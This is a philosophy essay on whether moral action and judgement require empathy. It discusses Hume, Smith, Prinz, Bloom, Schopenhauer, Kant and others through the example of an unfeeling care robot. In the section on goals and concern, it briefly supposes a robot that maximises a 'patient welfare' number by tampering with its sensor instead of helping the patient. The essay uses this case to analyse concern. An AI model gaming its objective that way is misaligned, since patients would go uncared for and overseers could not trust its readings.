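Adam Smith opens his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by saying that however selfish we suppose people to be, something in their nature interests them in the fortunes of others. He puts more weight than Hume on imagination. In his account, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, so we can feel for someone who does not feel what we do, such as a man who has lost his reason and is laughing and singing. Smith says we approve of a person's reaction if it matches what we would feel in their place.

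Smith thinks that to judge our own conduct, we have to look at it as a well-informed, impartial spectator would. He imagines a humane European who hears that an earthquake has destroyed China and killed its people. The man would express his sorrow and then sleep soundly, though he would lie awake if he expected to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing all those people to save the finger. Smith attributes this horror to reason, principle and conscience, through which we see ourselves as the spectator would. He thinks benevolence can't explain it, because benevolence is too weak to overcome self-love.

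Hume's general point of view mostly corrects what we say about people's characters, whereas Smith's spectator also has authority over what we do. This brings Smith nearer to Kant. Smith discusses a man who is too cold by temperament to feel much gratitude but still treats his benefactor properly because he respects the rules of duty. Smith says such a man is not the best of his kind, but is perhaps the second best. He will miss some of the small attentions that a warmer man would think of.

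A robot might calculate how an informed and impartial spectator would judge leaving the woman on the floor. But Smith holds that this judgement moves us because we want to deserve approval and dread deserving contempt, and the robot would feel neither the desire nor the dread.

### Slote's warmth

Slote bases moral judgement on empathy with the person who helps, rather than with the person helped. If the nurse acts from concern, she shows warmth towards the woman, and an observer who empathises with the nurse feels warmed in turn. Slote thinks this second warmth is moral approval. He thinks disapproval is the chill the observer feels from the coldness of a callous nurse. Prinz (2011), in *Against Empathy*, illustrates the difference from Hume with a gift to the needy. On his reading of Hume, we approve by sharing the recipients' pleasure, while for Slote we approve by empathising with the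 giver's motives.

Slote holds that an act is wrong if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. On his view, a right act expresses such concern, or at least does not show a lack of it.

It is not clear what this implies about Kant's cold man. He has no empathic concern, but it would be strange to call his help wrong. Slote could say that the help itself does not express a lack of concern, because a concerned person would have done the same. But a concerned person would also have fetched the blanket that the care robot fetches, so its act would pass the test as well. If Slote says instead that the actual motive decides the matter, the robot fails, but so does the cold man. (Autistic people who find empathy difficult and have firm moral commitments are a related challenge to his theory.)

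### Ways in which empathy might be necessary

Jesse Prinz is a sentimentalist too, and he says he follows Hume closely in holding that moral judgements consist of feelings. But he denies that moral judgements need empathy, by which he means affective empathy. The claim that morality "requires" empathy can mean several things, and he argues against each.

Prinz rejects the suggestion that empathy is part of a moral judgement, because the onlooker's feelings do not match those of the people involved. Someone who receives help feels grateful and perhaps relieved, and the helper feels kindness or pity, but an onlooker who approves feels admiration. Someone who has just been robbed feels vulnerable, while the onlooker feels angry with the robber. The victim may be angry too, but the onlooker need not have caught her anger, since we also get angry on behalf of people who have not noticed that a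 pickpocket has robbed them. If the onlooker has caught the victim's anger, the victim already disapproved, so the disapproval came before the empathy.

Against Slote, Prinz points out that a recovering paedophile may empathise with another paedophile and still condemn him harshly. We also do not blame people whose tastes we cannot share, although we fail to empathise with them. Slote has a partial defence, because the chill he describes is more than an absence of empathy. But a chill fits callousness better than hot-blooded wrongs. We disapprove of a man who beats his brother in a jealous rage, even though he is not cold.

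Hume's better defence is to treat empathy as a *cause* of approval. He says that qualities which please us produce love or esteem, which suggests that esteem follows from the shared pleasure and need not resemble it. Prinz objects that we often disapprove without empathising first. A person whose bicycle is stolen is outraged, and it makes little sense to say that she empathises with herself. We condemn tax evasion without picturing anyone who suffers from it. Prinz thinks that classifying an act as stealing is enough to make us angry, because we have learned to despise acts of that type. Empathy may also come first and make no difference, as when I feel for a burgled neighbour but would have thought burglary wrong anyway.

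Empathy is not at work every time we judge, but we must have learned to despise stealing somehow, and we may have needed empathy in childhood to do so. A girl who hits another child and feels nothing when he cries may learn that teachers punish hitting but not see what is bad about it. Prinz answers that punishment itself teaches a child to feel bad about causing harm. It can make her afraid, sad or ashamed, and it threatens the love she depends on. She also copies the outrage of adults and later directs it at others. Psychopaths lack empathy, but they also feel unusually little fear and sadness, so their moral failings do not show that the lack of empathy is the cause.

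Prinz's account explains how a child could come to hate hitting, but it explains less well how she would recognise a kind of harm that nobody has punished her for. If she spreads a rumour for the first time and finds a classmate in tears, she can learn from the tears that the rumour was like the hitting. She might see the likeness without sharing the classmate's misery, but she would need at least cognitive empathy, and the misery would have to matter to her.

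The same case suggests that empathy is a source of knowledge, and Prinz grants that it sometimes alerts us to a wrong we would have missed, such as a hurtful remark. But the speaker could have learned that the remark hurt because his friend told him, just as we know that bats use sonar without being able to imagine what it is like. Sharing the friend's distress may even make this harder to learn, since people who become upset often withdraw or turn defensive. The distress also doesn't prove that the remark was wrong, because the friend may be upset by a truth she needed to hear. Prinz adds that when we justify a judgement by asking people to imagine the victim's pain, the harm to the victim makes the act wrong, and our shared feeling only draws attention to it.

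Finally, empathy might be necessary as a *motive*. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades testing the hypothesis that empathic concern produces a desire for another person's welfare as an end in itself. The National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) reports his conclusion that laboratory experiments support it quite strongly. In some of these experiments, participants he had induced to empathise with a peer were willing to take electric shocks in the peer's place. Prinz suspects that they also expected to feel guilty if they refused and pleased if they agreed, and that these expectations together might explain the result. He also cites work finding that empathy makes people more helpful only when helping requires little sacrifice.

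More recent evidence is mixed. McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024), in *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, repeated a 1986 experiment on empathy and helping with 280 students. Asking the students to take a needy person's perspective did not significantly change how much they helped. Whatever these experiments show, Prinz needs only the weaker claim that people can do good from motives other than empathy, which is hard to deny. People campaign against unjust laws out of anger, and return lost wallets because they would feel guilty if they kept them.

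*Empathy and Its Role in Morality* (2015) defends empathy against Prinz by arguing only that it is sometimes necessary for identifying the right action, for getting a person to do it, and for her to deserve the most praise for it. Prinz can accept the first two claims without giving up his view, because he denies only that morality always needs empathy. The claim about praise bears more directly on Kant. If it is true, the cold man earns less credit than a warm person who helps from duty, but he may still earn some. *Why Does Empathy Matter for Morality* (2019) objects that Prinz concentrates on moral judgement, although moral competence includes more than judging. Most of his arguments concern what a spectator needs in order to disapprove of a burglar, so the objection is fair against anyone who uses them to decide whether the care robot, which is not a spectator, acts morally.

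### The evidence on partiality

Prinz also thinks that empathy is often bad for morality because it is partial. He cites a brain-imaging study in which white and Chinese participants responded more to the pain of people from their own ethnic group, and other research in which two identifiable victims aroused less empathy than one.

Batson and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this in 1995. Participants listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictitious ten-year-old girl whom they believed to be real. She had a terminal illness and was on a waiting list for a drug that would make her more comfortable. The experimenters asked some participants to stay objective and others to imagine how Sheri felt. They then let each participant move her into a group that would get help immediately, but explained that children who were ahead of her because they were in greater need or had waited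 longer would then have to wait even longer. Of the participants who had imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had tried to stay objective.

In a companion experiment, participants assigned other people to better and worse tasks. Feeling empathy for one of the workers made them more likely to favour that worker, but those who did so agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral.

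Later experiments have tested similar conflicts with money:

- In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, participants divided real money with another person. They normally split it roughly evenly, but gave away more than 70 per cent after they saw the recipient suffering.
- Wang (2025), in *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, tested 111 Chinese children aged ten to twelve. Those induced to feel concern for another child accepted more offers that were unfair to themselves, and turned down more offers that were unfair in their own favour.
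- In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 participants judged a 90–10 split. When they felt concern for the person responsible, their average rating of its fairness rose from 1.15 to 2.16, and their moral outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94.
- *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* found no effect when participants did a common perspective-taking exercise before dividing money with someone.

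None of these studies repeats the waiting-list choice, and the last one is a reason not to assume that telling people to imagine another person's feelings always changes their behaviour. The 90–10 result is the most troubling for a defender of empathy, because empathy seems to have changed the judgement of fairness itself, whereas Batson's participants could still see that they had been unfair. But the study had so few participants that it would be unwise to rely on this result alone. The first two results are also less damaging to the case for empathy than Batson's, because giving away one's own money is generous, whereas moving Sheri up the list made other sick children wait longer.

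It is less clear whether any of this evidence concerns empathy as Prinz defines it. In *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality* (2013), he objects that Batson's measure is really one of concern, because it refers to emotion directed at another person's welfare and does not isolate shared feeling. He adds that studies said to show the value of empathy may therefore show the value of concern. By the same reasoning, studies said to show the dangers of empathy may show the dangers of concern. Prinz takes the definition he criticises from Batson's 1995 paper, yet in *Against Empathy* he uses that paper as evidence that empathy is partial, and a few pages later says that concern avoids this problem. If Batson's measure is one of concern, the paper is evidence that concern is partial.

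### Bloom, and what Hume and Slote can reply

The psychologist Paul Bloom later made the case at book length in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares empathy to a spotlight, which shows one person brightly and leaves everyone else in the dark. We feel it most readily for people who are attractive, nearby or like ourselves. It is also insensitive to numbers, so one girl in a well can matter more to us than thousands of deaths reported as a statistic. Bloom wants us to care about other people without feeling their pain, and to use reason to decide how to help them, an approach he calls rational compassion.

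Bloom also relies on the Sheri Summers experiment, so he faces the same difficulty as Prinz. If the participants felt compassion for Sheri, then compassion, like empathy, focuses on one person at the expense of others. The rational part of Bloom's "rational compassion", a rule that help goes to those in greatest need, would have helped the other children.

Hume's reply is that we correct our sympathies by taking up a general point of view. Prinz calls this bad psychology, arguing that we rarely take up such a view and that empathy is probably the main thing that stops us. His objection does not by itself defeat Hume's theory of judgement, since Hume admits that our passions seldom follow the correction and claims only that our verdicts do. Batson's companion experiment fits Hume's claim quite well, because the participants judged impartially yet acted with partiality. But Hume's reply does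 not help someone who thinks that empathy is a good *motive*, because the correction often fails to change our motives.

A defender of empathy can add that we have some control over whom we empathize with. If the participants had also heard interviews with the children ahead of Sheri, they would have felt for all of them, and Sheri would have lost her advantage. But they would still have needed a way to decide between the children, and comparing how strongly they felt for each would not have been fair.

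Slote thinks we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and more to a child drowning in front of us than to one we could save by sending money abroad, because we naturally feel more empathy for them. Many people agree with him about their own children. But the brain-imaging study suggests that empathy also varies with race, and hardly anyone thinks we owe less to people of another race. Slote can answer that empathy which varies with race is not fully developed, but he then has to explain why fully developed empathy can favour one's daughter but not one's race. It is hard to see how he could do this without appealing to fairness or some other standard besides empathy.

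### Emotion without empathy

In place of empathy, Prinz offers other emotions. We feel anger when someone harms a person or violates her rights, contempt for crimes against the community, and disgust at acts we see as polluting the body. When we have done wrong ourselves, we feel guilt. On his view, to judge that burglary is wrong is to feel one of these emotions towards it. He thinks they apply more widely than empathy because they are directed at types of action, so we can be outraged by a genocide without picturing any of its victims.

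Prinz admits that these emotions are biased too. He suggests that their bias may come from empathy, but he gives little evidence for this, and anger seems capable of being biased without empathy. Football supporters are furious about a foul on one of their players but excuse the same foul by their own side, and they can do this without sharing the injured player's pain.

Even if Prinz is right, his argument does not show that the care robot can make moral judgements, because he holds that they require emotion, though not empathy. The robot may store the sentence "theft is wrong" and report anyone who takes a patient's purse, but it is not angry with the thief, so by Prinz's standard it has not judged that the theft was wrong. Prinz also leaves open whether morality requires concern for others. If it does, the robot fails that requirement too.

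On Prinz's view, Kant's cold man can still make moral judgements, because a man who is indifferent to other people's suffering can feel guilty about breaking a promise. Kant would say that the man feels guilty because he already judges that he has done wrong, whereas Prinz thinks that the feeling is the judgement. They would therefore disagree about a machine that could tell right from wrong and choose accordingly without feeling anything. They might agree about a robot that felt pain whenever a patient did but had no sense of guilt or obligation. Prinz would deny that it made moral judgements, even though it had affective empathy.

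## Whether a moral act must be done for the sake of the person affected

Even someone who accepts all of Prinz's arguments may feel that the care robot does not help the woman *for her sake*. This could mean either that a moral act must aim at the good of the being it affects, or that the agent must feel something for that being.

People can satisfy either claim without the other. A nurse in personal distress who covers the woman to avoid seeing the blood feels a great deal but is not aiming at the woman's good. A surgeon on her ninth operation of the day may feel nothing for the patient and still do everything for his benefit. Intending something that happens to be good for the other person is not enough either. A nurse might want the woman to be warm only because the ward manager checks patients' temperatures. To help the woman for her own sake, the nurse has to want her to be warm and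 safe as an end, not as a means to something else.

### Schopenhauer on compassion

In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), Schopenhauer argues that a moral act must aim at another person's well-being and must come from feeling, and he tries to derive the second claim from the first. He starts from the premise that whatever moves the will concerns someone's well-being or suffering, either the agent's or another person's. An act that ultimately aims at the agent's own well-being is egoistic and has no moral worth. Such acts include giving to the poor for the sake of heaven, reputation or self-approval, and supporting a rule of mutual aid because one may need aid someday. Acts that aim at another person's suffering are malicious. That leaves only acts that ultimately aim at another person's well-being, so only they can have moral worth.

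When Schopenhauer considers what a person gets from a charitable act, he doesn't mention feeling. He answers that the poor man's lot is a little lighter, and "otherwise absolutely nothing".

Schopenhauer appeals to feeling to explain how someone else's woe could move me. He thinks it can do so only if I suffer with the other person, so that the difference between us disappears to some extent. He calls this compassion. I know all along that the other person is the sufferer, and I feel the pain as his rather than imagining that it is mine. Schopenhauer finds this process mysterious and explains it by the metaphysical theory that separate individuals are ultimately an illusion.

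Both parts of the argument are open to doubt. Kant would reject the premise that every motive concerns somebody's weal or woe, because he thinks respect for the moral law can also move us. Schopenhauer treats obedience to an absolute command as fear of whoever issued it. Kant agrees that obedience from fear has no moral worth, but denies that acting from duty is obedience of this kind. Acting for someone's sake also doesn't seem to require suffering with them, since I can close a window because a colleague is cold without feeling cold or sorry myself. Schopenhauer would have to say either that I feel more than I notice or that I am secretly pleasing myself, and he gives no independent evidence for either.

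Schopenhauer derives two virtues from compassion. In its weaker degree, compassion keeps a person from harming others, which is the origin of justice. In its stronger degree, it moves a person to help them, which is loving-kindness. His moral principle combines the two: harm no one, and help everyone as far as you can.

Justice is the harder virtue for Schopenhauer to explain, because an honest person pays her taxes without feeling compassion for the state. He admits that state coffers cannot be an object of compassion, and thinks this is why people feel less guilty about cheating the state than about cheating a poor man. He says they still disapprove of it because the cheat breaks the rule of respecting *every* right. In his view, good people adopt this rule because they have learned how much suffering injustice causes. They need not feel compassion on each occasion, when it would often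 come too late. He compares moral principles to a reservoir that stores water from a spring that does not always flow.

For Schopenhauer, a just man can act on a rule while feeling nothing at the time, and his act still has moral worth because the rule comes from his compassion. This brings Schopenhauer closer to Kant, although he says that an act inspired solely by Kant's principle would be a piece of "philosophic pedantry".

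### Caius and Titus

Schopenhauer offers a thought experiment as a decisive test. Two young men, Caius and Titus, are each in love with a woman who prefers a rival. Each decides to murder his rival, certain that nobody will suspect him, but gives up the plan after a struggle with himself. The reader may pick Caius's reason from any moral theory. If Caius follows Kant, he says that his maxim would not have made a valid rule for all rational beings, and that he would have treated his rival merely as a means. If he follows the German philosopher Christian Wolff, he says that the murder would not have made him or anyone else more perfect. Titus says that the preparations forced him to think about his rival instead of his own passion. He saw for the first time what was going to happen to the man, felt sorry for him, and could not kill him.

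Schopenhauer asks which of the two is the better man, which had the purer motive, and which we would rather trust with our own fate. He expects us to choose Titus each time.

In *Schopenhauer's Titus Argument*, Marshall defends the argument but admits that it is somewhat unfair to Caius, who talks like a textbook. A more appealing Kantian Caius would say he realised that his rival was another person like himself, with a dignity that demanded respect. Titus would sound just as strange if he announced, like Schopenhauer, that the distinction between individuals was illusory. Once Caius has the better speech, it is no longer obvious that Titus is the better man. Caius sounded bad at first because his rival hardly figured in his reasons. The philosopher Raimond Gaita, whom Marshall discusses, makes a similar point about remorse. If a wrongdoer cried "My God what have I done? I have violated my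 freely chosen principles", it would sound like a parody because he does not mention the person he wronged.

It is also doubtful that we should trust Titus with our fate. He stopped only because the preparations made him picture his rival, and he might have gone through with the murder if the method had been quicker. Caius, if his principles were firm, would spare even a rival he never pictured or one who disgusted him. Marshall replies that Schopenhauer is not really concerned with reliability here, and would claim only that compassion makes a person more reliable, all else being equal.

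Titus also seems better than Caius in some other cases, such as Kant's lying promise, which Marshall suggests. Caius refrains from lying because he cannot universalise his maxim, and Titus because he thinks of the lender's trust or disappointment. But critics point out that we don't want pity for a violent criminal to guide the judge who sentences him. Schopenhauer can dismiss this case because he thinks the desire for retribution comes from failing to see that the criminal and his victim are at bottom one, but few philosophers now accept that. There are also cases that don't involve punishment, such as when two patients need the last free bed and the better nurse is not the one who feels sorrier for one of them.

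According to Marshall, the argument rests on the principle that a morally worthy act requires the agent to be directly moved by grasping another's state, which does not mention compassion. To test whether feeling matters as well, we need a case in which only the feeling changes. Suppose a third man, Sextus, sees as clearly as Titus what his rival would go through, and gives up the plan for that reason, but feels no pity. Many people would like Titus better. But Sextus's motive doesn't seem impure, and he certainly isn't like a Caius worried about his own perfection. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim about the aim much better than the claim about feeling.

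### The hospital visitor

In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Stocker (1976) raises a similar worry about everyday kindness. You are in hospital, bored and lonely, and a friend comes across town to see you. You thank him warmly, and he says that he is only doing his duty. At first you take this for modesty, but he means it. He came because he thought he ought to, not because of you, and the visit is no longer much comfort.

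Stocker uses "schizophrenia" to mean a split between what a theory tells people to value and what motivates them. He thinks we cannot achieve what modern ethical theories call valuable if we also take our motives from those theories. This is a problem for utilitarians as well as Kantians, since a friend who visited to increase the general happiness would be no better company than one who visited out of duty.

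The visitor may be in a good mood and enjoy the outing, so he does not necessarily lack feeling. But his reason for coming involves you only as an occasion to do his duty, and he would have had the same reason to visit anyone else in your bed.

Some of your disappointment, however, is about friendship rather than moral worth. Suppose a volunteer visits strangers in hospital because she thinks nobody should have to be there alone. She too would have visited whoever was in the bed, but her patients do not feel cheated. Stocker's visitor fails as a friend, but whether he also fails morally depends on what he means by "duty".

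### One thought too many

The philosopher Bernard Williams made a related objection using a case from Charles Fried. Smyth (2018) explains in *Integration and Authority* that Fried imagined a man who can save only one of two people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Fried thought it would be absurd to make the man flip a coin, but that this needed explaining. Callcut reports that Fried suggested chance determined whose spouse was in a position to help, so saving the wife is no more unfair than holding a lottery.

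Williams objected to the search for such an explanation. The wife might hope that her husband's only motivating thought would be that she was his wife. If he also thinks it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind, he has "one thought too many".

Unlike Stocker's visitor, this husband acts for the sake of the person he helps. Williams objects that the husband's love does not move him until he has checked it against a moral principle. Callcut thinks Williams is mainly concerned with a tension between love and morality. If so, the case does not show that helping a stranger has moral worth only if one cares about her, and the night nurse is a stranger to the woman on the floor.

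Smyth thinks Williams made two mistakes. Williams focused on what the husband thinks at the moment of the rescue, although a moral theory can advise people to develop habits of acting without stopping to think. He also seemed to object to any theoretical justification of the rescue, and that objection would be unfair to someone trying to explain what makes this a good husband. But Smyth thinks a problem remains for Kantians, because the husband has to be able to accept their justification and go on loving his wife in the same way.

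The justification that Smyth finds in the Kantians Marcia Baron and Robert Louden has two parts. Kant's law permits the husband to favour his wife, since he can will that everyone take special care of the people they love. He also has an indirect duty to form loving relationships, because they help him do his other duties. A husband who believed this would have to regard his marriage as partly an aid to good conduct, which his wife might well object to.

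However, Kant can justify the rescue more directly. He thinks we have a duty to help people in need, and the husband fulfills it when he pulls his wife out of the water. Kant adds in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that we may do much more for those close to us than for others. The husband can therefore think of his wife as someone who needs him rather than as a chance to practice morality.

### Caring about rightness as such

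In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith turned Williams's worry into a general charge. It depends on a distinction between a *de dicto* desire to do what is right, whatever that may be, and a *de re* desire to do a particular thing that is in fact right, such as relieving someone's pain. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, identifies the first with Kant's motive of duty and notes that many philosophers now think the second is the one that deserves praise.

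Smith argues from what happens when good people change their minds. If a colleague convinces a good nurse that it is wrong to tie confused patients to their beds, she will soon want to stop doing it. Externalists think a moral judgement does not motivate anyone by itself. Smith says they can explain the nurse's new desire only by supposing that she already wanted to do whatever was right. She would then care about leaving patients free only because it is right, not for their sake. Smith objects that this "elevates a moral fetish into the one and only moral virtue".

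Smith objects that the nurse has no underived concern for her patients. This is a good objection to someone who cares only about doing right, but a person can want to do right and also care about her patients directly. Lillehammer denies both that a *de dicto* concern for what is right is a fetish and that the *de re* kind is always better. Suppose a nurse has come to loathe a patient who spits at her every night. She may have no direct concern for him left and may wash and feed him only because she thinks she ought to, but it would be odd to hold that motive against her.

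Bosco (2025) argues that nobody considers it a fetish to want to do whatever is good for one's health, which is similar to wanting to do whatever is right. *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic* defends Smith by defining a fetish as devotion to something that does not deserve it, and claims that rightness is not a worthwhile goal. This is hard to believe when someone doesn't know what to do. A nurse who wonders whether to tell a dying man how ill he is may care about both honesty and his peace of mind. Unless she also wants to find out which course is right, she has no reason to keep thinking once one of these concerns feels stronger.

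### What Kantians can reply

Herman's idea that duty can stay in the background answers part of the criticism. The visitor can come because he wants to cheer up his friend, while his sense of duty would stop him if visiting meant leaving a sick child alone. But the idea does not answer the criticism in the case of the cold man or a visitor who has no wish to come, because duty has to be their motive.

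Kant's formula of humanity offers a better answer. If someone asks the cold man why he ought to help the woman, he can say that she is a person, an end in herself, and that her ends should as far as possible be his ends too. "Because it is my duty" is then shorthand for a reason about her. Similarly, someone who repays a loan because he owes the money is responding to the lender's claim, even if he mentions only the debt. Stocker's visitor might have disappointed his friend less if he had explained his reason more fully. Goy, in *Immanuel Kant on the Moral Feeling of Respect*, reads Kant's respect as respect for the moral person as well as for the law, and notes that we must limit our self-esteem to leave room for esteem of others, as the more appealing Caius has learned to do.

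This reply has a gap, because the formula values people as rational beings. The woman on the floor may have such severe dementia that she can no longer set ends for herself, and a dog with a broken leg never could. Most of us would still want to relieve their pain for their sake. Kant says we have no duties *to* animals, and should avoid cruelty to them because it dulls our sympathy and makes us treat one another worse. Schopenhauer called it revolting to deny that we have duties to animals, and he thought compassion's extension to them counted in its favour. Some Kantians now want to include animals. Marshall quotes Korsgaard as saying that people and other animals can themselves tell us what to do and make us do it. But someone who says this can't base all our duties to others on their rationality.

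Kant's idea of practical love, which consists in doing good rather than feeling affection, bears more directly on the question of aim. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes the duty of love as a duty to make other people's ends one's own, as long as those ends are not immoral. Someone who hands out soup only to have a clean record has not made the recipients' ends their own, even if the soup is good.

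Smith could object that such a person adopts the other's good only *because* it is her duty, so her concern for the other still derives from a concern for duty. But having a reason to adopt an end does not turn that end into a means. Suppose a woman takes in her dead sister's son because she promised to, and has no affection for him at first. She looks for a school that suits him, finds out what he likes to eat and sits up with him when he is ill. If his welfare were a means to keeping her promise, she could do the minimum needed to keep it. The boy's good is her end, and the promise explains why she adopted it.

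Kant can agree that helping someone from duty means aiming at her good, while denying that it requires feeling affection for her. But he would not agree that *every* moral act has to aim at someone's welfare. A man who repays Hume's miser may know that the money will do the miser no good. We can still say that he acts for the miser's sake in a wider sense, because he pays out of recognition of the miser's right to the money.

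### Responding to what makes an act right

Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits defend the view that responding to whatever makes an act right is enough for moral worth. Arpaly's best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to steal someone's property and ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he cannot do it, and he blames himself for his weakness. According to Arpaly, Huck is responding to Jim as a fellow human being and deserves moral credit, even though he would deny it. Kant could not credit him with acting from duty, since Huck thinks his duty is to do the opposite.

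Sliwa would not give him full credit either, because he does not know that he is doing the right thing. A nurse who gives in to any patient who cries shows why Sliwa requires this knowledge. The nurse sits with a crying man because he is distressed, which is what makes it right to sit with him. But she would also unlock the medicine cupboard for a patient who cried because it was locked.

A defender of Arpaly and Markovits can answer that the nurse responds to only part of what matters, since it is right to give in to distress only when nothing more important counts against it. But a nurse who took all this into account would be close to knowing which act was right, so the two sides would have less to disagree about. Sliwa's requirement is plausible for a nurse who must weigh competing claims. It seems too strong for Huck, whose loyalty to Jim is hardly a lucky guess, even though he has the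 wrong theory about it.

### Two robots

Suppose two care robots each find an injured woman on the floor and give her exactly the help that the original care robot gave. The rule robot is moved by the thought "rule 7 applies", rule 7 being "help anyone who is injured". The need robot is moved by the thought "she is hurt and needs help". Neither feels anything. (Whether any machine can act for a reason at all is a further question. Assume here that both of these do.)

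Nobody watching the rule robot and the need robot could tell them apart, but they would behave differently in other circumstances. If an engineer changed rule 7 to exclude patients who had already fallen twice that week, the rule robot would roll past a patient's third fall, while the need robot would stop. If the engineer extended the rule to anyone lying on the floor, the rule robot would bring a blanket to a man doing back exercises.

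The rule robot is much like Stocker's visitor, since the woman is only an occasion for applying the rule. It does not even have the fetish that Smith describes, because it is moved by the rule and not by the rightness of following it. Arpaly and Markovits would give it no credit, because the woman's injury makes helping her right, and would do so even if nobody had ever written rule 7. On their view, the need robot could deserve credit. Sliwa would also ask whether the need robot knows that helping is right and cares about that. The rule robot could satisfy her only if it knew that rule 7 was a good rule and followed it for that reason.

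Kant's verdict depends on why each robot acts, which the example doesn't specify. The rule robot resembles the clerk who obeys office regulations, unless it recognises rule 7 as a law that its own reason would give to everyone. If the need robot made the woman's welfare its end because it recognises that persons have a claim to help, it acts from duty and shows practical love. But if it is simply drawn to people in need, as the sympathetic philanthropist is, though without his enjoyment, it would be just as willing to help the museum thief with his heavy load.

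Schopenhauer need not object to the rule as such, since he allows good people to act on rules. But a just man has filled the reservoir from his own compassion, and can draw on it again when he is tempted to break the rule. The rule robot's rule comes at best from the compassion of its designers. The need robot is more awkward for Schopenhauer. It aims at another's weal and at nothing else, so it satisfies his criterion of moral worth. He would have to say that such a robot is impossible, because he thinks nobody can have this aim without suffering with the other person. (Hume and Slote, who also base morality on shared feeling, would be dissatisfied with both robots.)

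### Whether a goal can be a form of concern

Whether the need robot is *concerned* about the woman depends partly on what sort of goal it has. A thermostat has a target temperature, but nobody thinks it cares whether the room is warm. If the robot's goal were to maximize a number labelled "patient welfare", it might tamper with the sensor instead of fetching a blanket, and then the woman's welfare would not be its goal. To aim at her good, it would have to take the blanket off when she got too hot, and listen when she said she did not want to go to hospital. It would also have to be willing to give up other goals, such as a full battery.

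Even if the robot does all this, a concerned nurse would differ from it because she would be glad if the woman recovered and sorry if she died. She need not feel anything while busy with the blanket, just as a father still cares about his daughter while asleep. But if the father woke to hear that she had been in an accident, arranged the best possible treatment, and never felt any worry or relief, we would start to doubt that he cared about her. The need robot is like this father. If the woman died, it would have failed to reach its goal, but it would go on to the next bed without feeling sorry.

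The Stoic whom Kant admired also goes on with his life if he cannot save his friend. We may find him cold, but we do not conclude that he wasn't trying to save his friend for the friend's sake. "Concern" can mean that someone's good is among my ends, and the need robot could be concerned in this sense. It can also mean that what happens to that person matters to me, and a robot that feels nothing has no concern of this kind.

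Someone who thinks that moral worth requires the second kind of concern has to explain what it adds, since the robot already has the same aim as the nurse. It might add vulnerability, because a nurse who cares will suffer if things go badly. But we do not usually give people more credit for an act because they would have been miserable if it had failed. The woman on the floor would probably still rather have the nurse, as Stocker's patient would rather have a friend than a dutiful visitor. She can still admit that the robot covered her with the blanket for her sake.

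## What psychopathy and autism show about morality without empathy

Kant's cold man and the need robot are imaginary, so philosophers can give them any minds they like. For evidence about real people, philosophers have turned to psychopathy and autism. Psychologists often describe psychopaths as people who reason well but feel little for anyone else. If psychopaths have no grasp of morality, this is some evidence that morality requires empathy. Psychologists have also said that autistic people lack empathy, yet many autistic people are plainly conscientious, which seems to be evidence that morality does not require empathy.

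Clinicians diagnose psychopathy by scoring a person from 0 to 2 on each of twenty traits, such as callousness, superficial charm, impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, as Wonderly explains in *Psychopathy, Agency, and Practical Reason*. A total of 30 is enough for a diagnosis, and the average person scores about 4. Kant's cold man lacks sympathy too, but he is honest and bears his own troubles patiently, while psychopaths tend to lie and act on impulse. This makes it hard to tell which of psychopaths' failings come from their lack of empathy.

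### Moral and conventional wrongs

Much of the debate about psychopaths concerns a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel used with children. The experimenter describes misdeeds such as pulling another child's hair or talking in class, and asks whether each would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) reports that children as young as three reliably say talking in class would then be acceptable but pulling hair would not.

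Psychologists call hair-pulling a moral wrong and talking in class a conventional one. They expect people to see moral wrongs as more serious than conventional ones, to believe that no authority can make them acceptable, and to explain why they are wrong by referring to the victim's welfare.

Levy points out that these marks do not always go together. Pinching someone hurts her, but it is less serious than parking across a motorway entrance at rush hour. A boxer can give his opponent permission to punch him, even though the rule against punching people is moral. Kant would add that a false promise to repay a loan is wrong even if the lender never misses the money. So someone could fail Turiel's test and still have moral views.

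### Blair's patients and Aharoni's prisoners

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave the test to a small group of psychopaths. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, they were patients in psychiatric hospitals whom the law classed as having psychopathic disorder. They largely failed to treat moral wrongs differently from breaches of convention. Blair attributed this to their lack of empathy. Someone who is unmoved by a victim's suffering will not see it as a reason against hurting her that holds whatever the rules are, so he will think hitting someone is wrong only in the way that parking on a double yellow line is.

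This explanation predicts that psychopaths would call every misdeed acceptable once an authority allowed it. But Blair's patients tended to say that even talking in class would be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Blair suggested that they were trying to seem reformed in the hope of early release. Other writers have taken the answers at face value and concluded that psychopaths see all rules as moral rules.

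Nerantzi nevertheless cites Blair's work as evidence that psychopaths treat all wrongs as conventional, partly because of the reasons they gave. When asked why it is wrong to hit a child to make her cry, some replied, "It's not socially acceptable". This answer suggests that they were not thinking of the child's pain. But Blair's patients said the rules would hold even if an authority waived them, which still counts against Nerantzi's reading.

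*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), by Eyal Aharoni and two colleagues, tried to remove prisoners' incentive to look reformed. It compared 109 prisoners, who had varying degrees of psychopathy, with one another and with healthy people outside prison. The researchers told participants that half of the misdeeds on a list would be wrong whatever the rules were, and asked them to pick these out, so a prisoner would gain nothing by calling everything wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict their accuracy, although IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

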